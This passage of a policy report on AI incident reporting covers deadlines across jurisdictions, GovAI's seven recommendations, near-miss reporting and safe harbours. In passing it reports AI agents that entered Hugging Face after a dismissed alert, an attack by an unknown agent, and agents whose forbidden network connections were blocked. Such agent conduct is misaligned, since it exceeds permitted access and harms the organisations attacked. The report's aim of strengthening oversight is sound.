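|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Saturday, 6 March | Saturday, 20 March, but the company should update its first report at once |
| California | No duty | Thursday, 25 March; Thursday, 11 March, at 14:00 if more lives are in imminent danger |
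| New York and Illinois | No duty | Saturday, 13 March, at 14:00 |
| US stock market rules | Friday, 5 March, if the company finds the theft material on 1 March | An update if the effect on the company has changed |
| White House task force | Immediately | Immediately |

A prosecutor might argue that the company should have counted from the theft. By that count, New York's deadline passed on Thursday, 4 March, at 09:00 San Francisco time, and California's would fall on Tuesday, 16 March. The company could avoid the argument by sending all three states a short precautionary notice in the first 72 hours. The notice would take almost no extra work, since the company has to write down the same facts for the authorities in Brussels anyway.

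The 72-hour deadline after the death falls on a Saturday afternoon, when the legal department is probably off work, so someone on call needs the authority to send the notice. If the thief also took customers' personal data, European data protection law would set another 72-hour deadline, ending on 4 March.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that the reporting rules leave too much to chance, because the public learned of the 2026 incidents mainly from companies' disclosures, victims and researchers. It recommends that lawmakers:

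1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
4. require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report from some legal consequences
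7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

Several of these proposals respond to what went wrong in 2026. Including tests and internal use would settle the argument over the EU's exemption, and nearly all the known cases began in one or the other. An independent investigator with legal powers could have examined how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings, which METR's assignment left out. With better identification of agents, Hugging Face would not have had to report an attack by an unknown agent to the police. The data rule matters because a company may delete its logs before an incident is detected.

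#### Near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, counts near misses as incidents because they could have caused harm. OpenAI's history supports this definition. Its staff dismissed an alert on 27 June. If the law had required them to report it within 72 hours, an outsider would have heard about it by 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The outsider would have had a chance to object, but might also have missed the danger, and the staff would first have had to recognise the event as reportable.

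Some incidents may be too frequent to report individually. Suppose a developer's agents perform 10 million tasks a day, and a network filter blocks a forbidden connection in one task out of 10,000. That makes 1,000 blocked connections a day, most of them probably insignificant. A regulator that received a report on each would soon stop reading them. Lawmakers could require a prompt report when only luck, an alert stranger or the last remaining safeguard prevented harm, as when a volunteer refused malicious code from an agent in AISI's tests. Developers could report quarterly totals for the rest.

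#### Safe harbour

A candid report might state that engineers saw an alert in June and let the agents continue. Other developers most need this kind of detail, but a victim's lawyer would also want to present it to a jury. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but doesn't protect the company from a lawsuit.

Without some protection from liability, companies have reason to report late and vaguely. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggests liability safe harbours for this reason. It also suggests that developers in voluntary schemes pay a kind of bond in advance, which they get back gradually as long as they take part in good faith.

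Aviation offers an encouraging precedent. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot who files within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot risks losing a licence, while an AI company may face billions of dollars in claims from people it has harmed.

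A safe harbour that erased those claims would be unfair to victims such as the hospital in the stolen-weights example, which didn't agree to give up its rights so that other developers could learn from the incident. A narrower safe harbour could stop a regulator from using the report itself to impose a fine, but leave victims free to sue and to prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. The company would lose the protection if it reported late, hid something important or failed to make the repairs it promised.

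Even a well-written safe harbour would apply only in the jurisdiction that granted it. If California promised not to use a report against a developer, the promise wouldn't bind the AI Office or an Australian prosecutor, and California might share the report with both. A company that has to warn four governments will word its report with the one most likely to penalise it in mind. Lawmakers would therefore learn more from GovAI's pilot if two or three jurisdictions ran it together and agreed in advance what each may do with the others' reports.

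Sharing lessons among developers raises a similar problem. The industry slides at NIST's workshop warn that a poorly designed system for exchanging information could accidentally trigger a formal reporting duty. A developer that discovers a flaw in a widely used test environment should be able to warn its rivals the same day, without first having to work out whether the warning would trigger such a duty.
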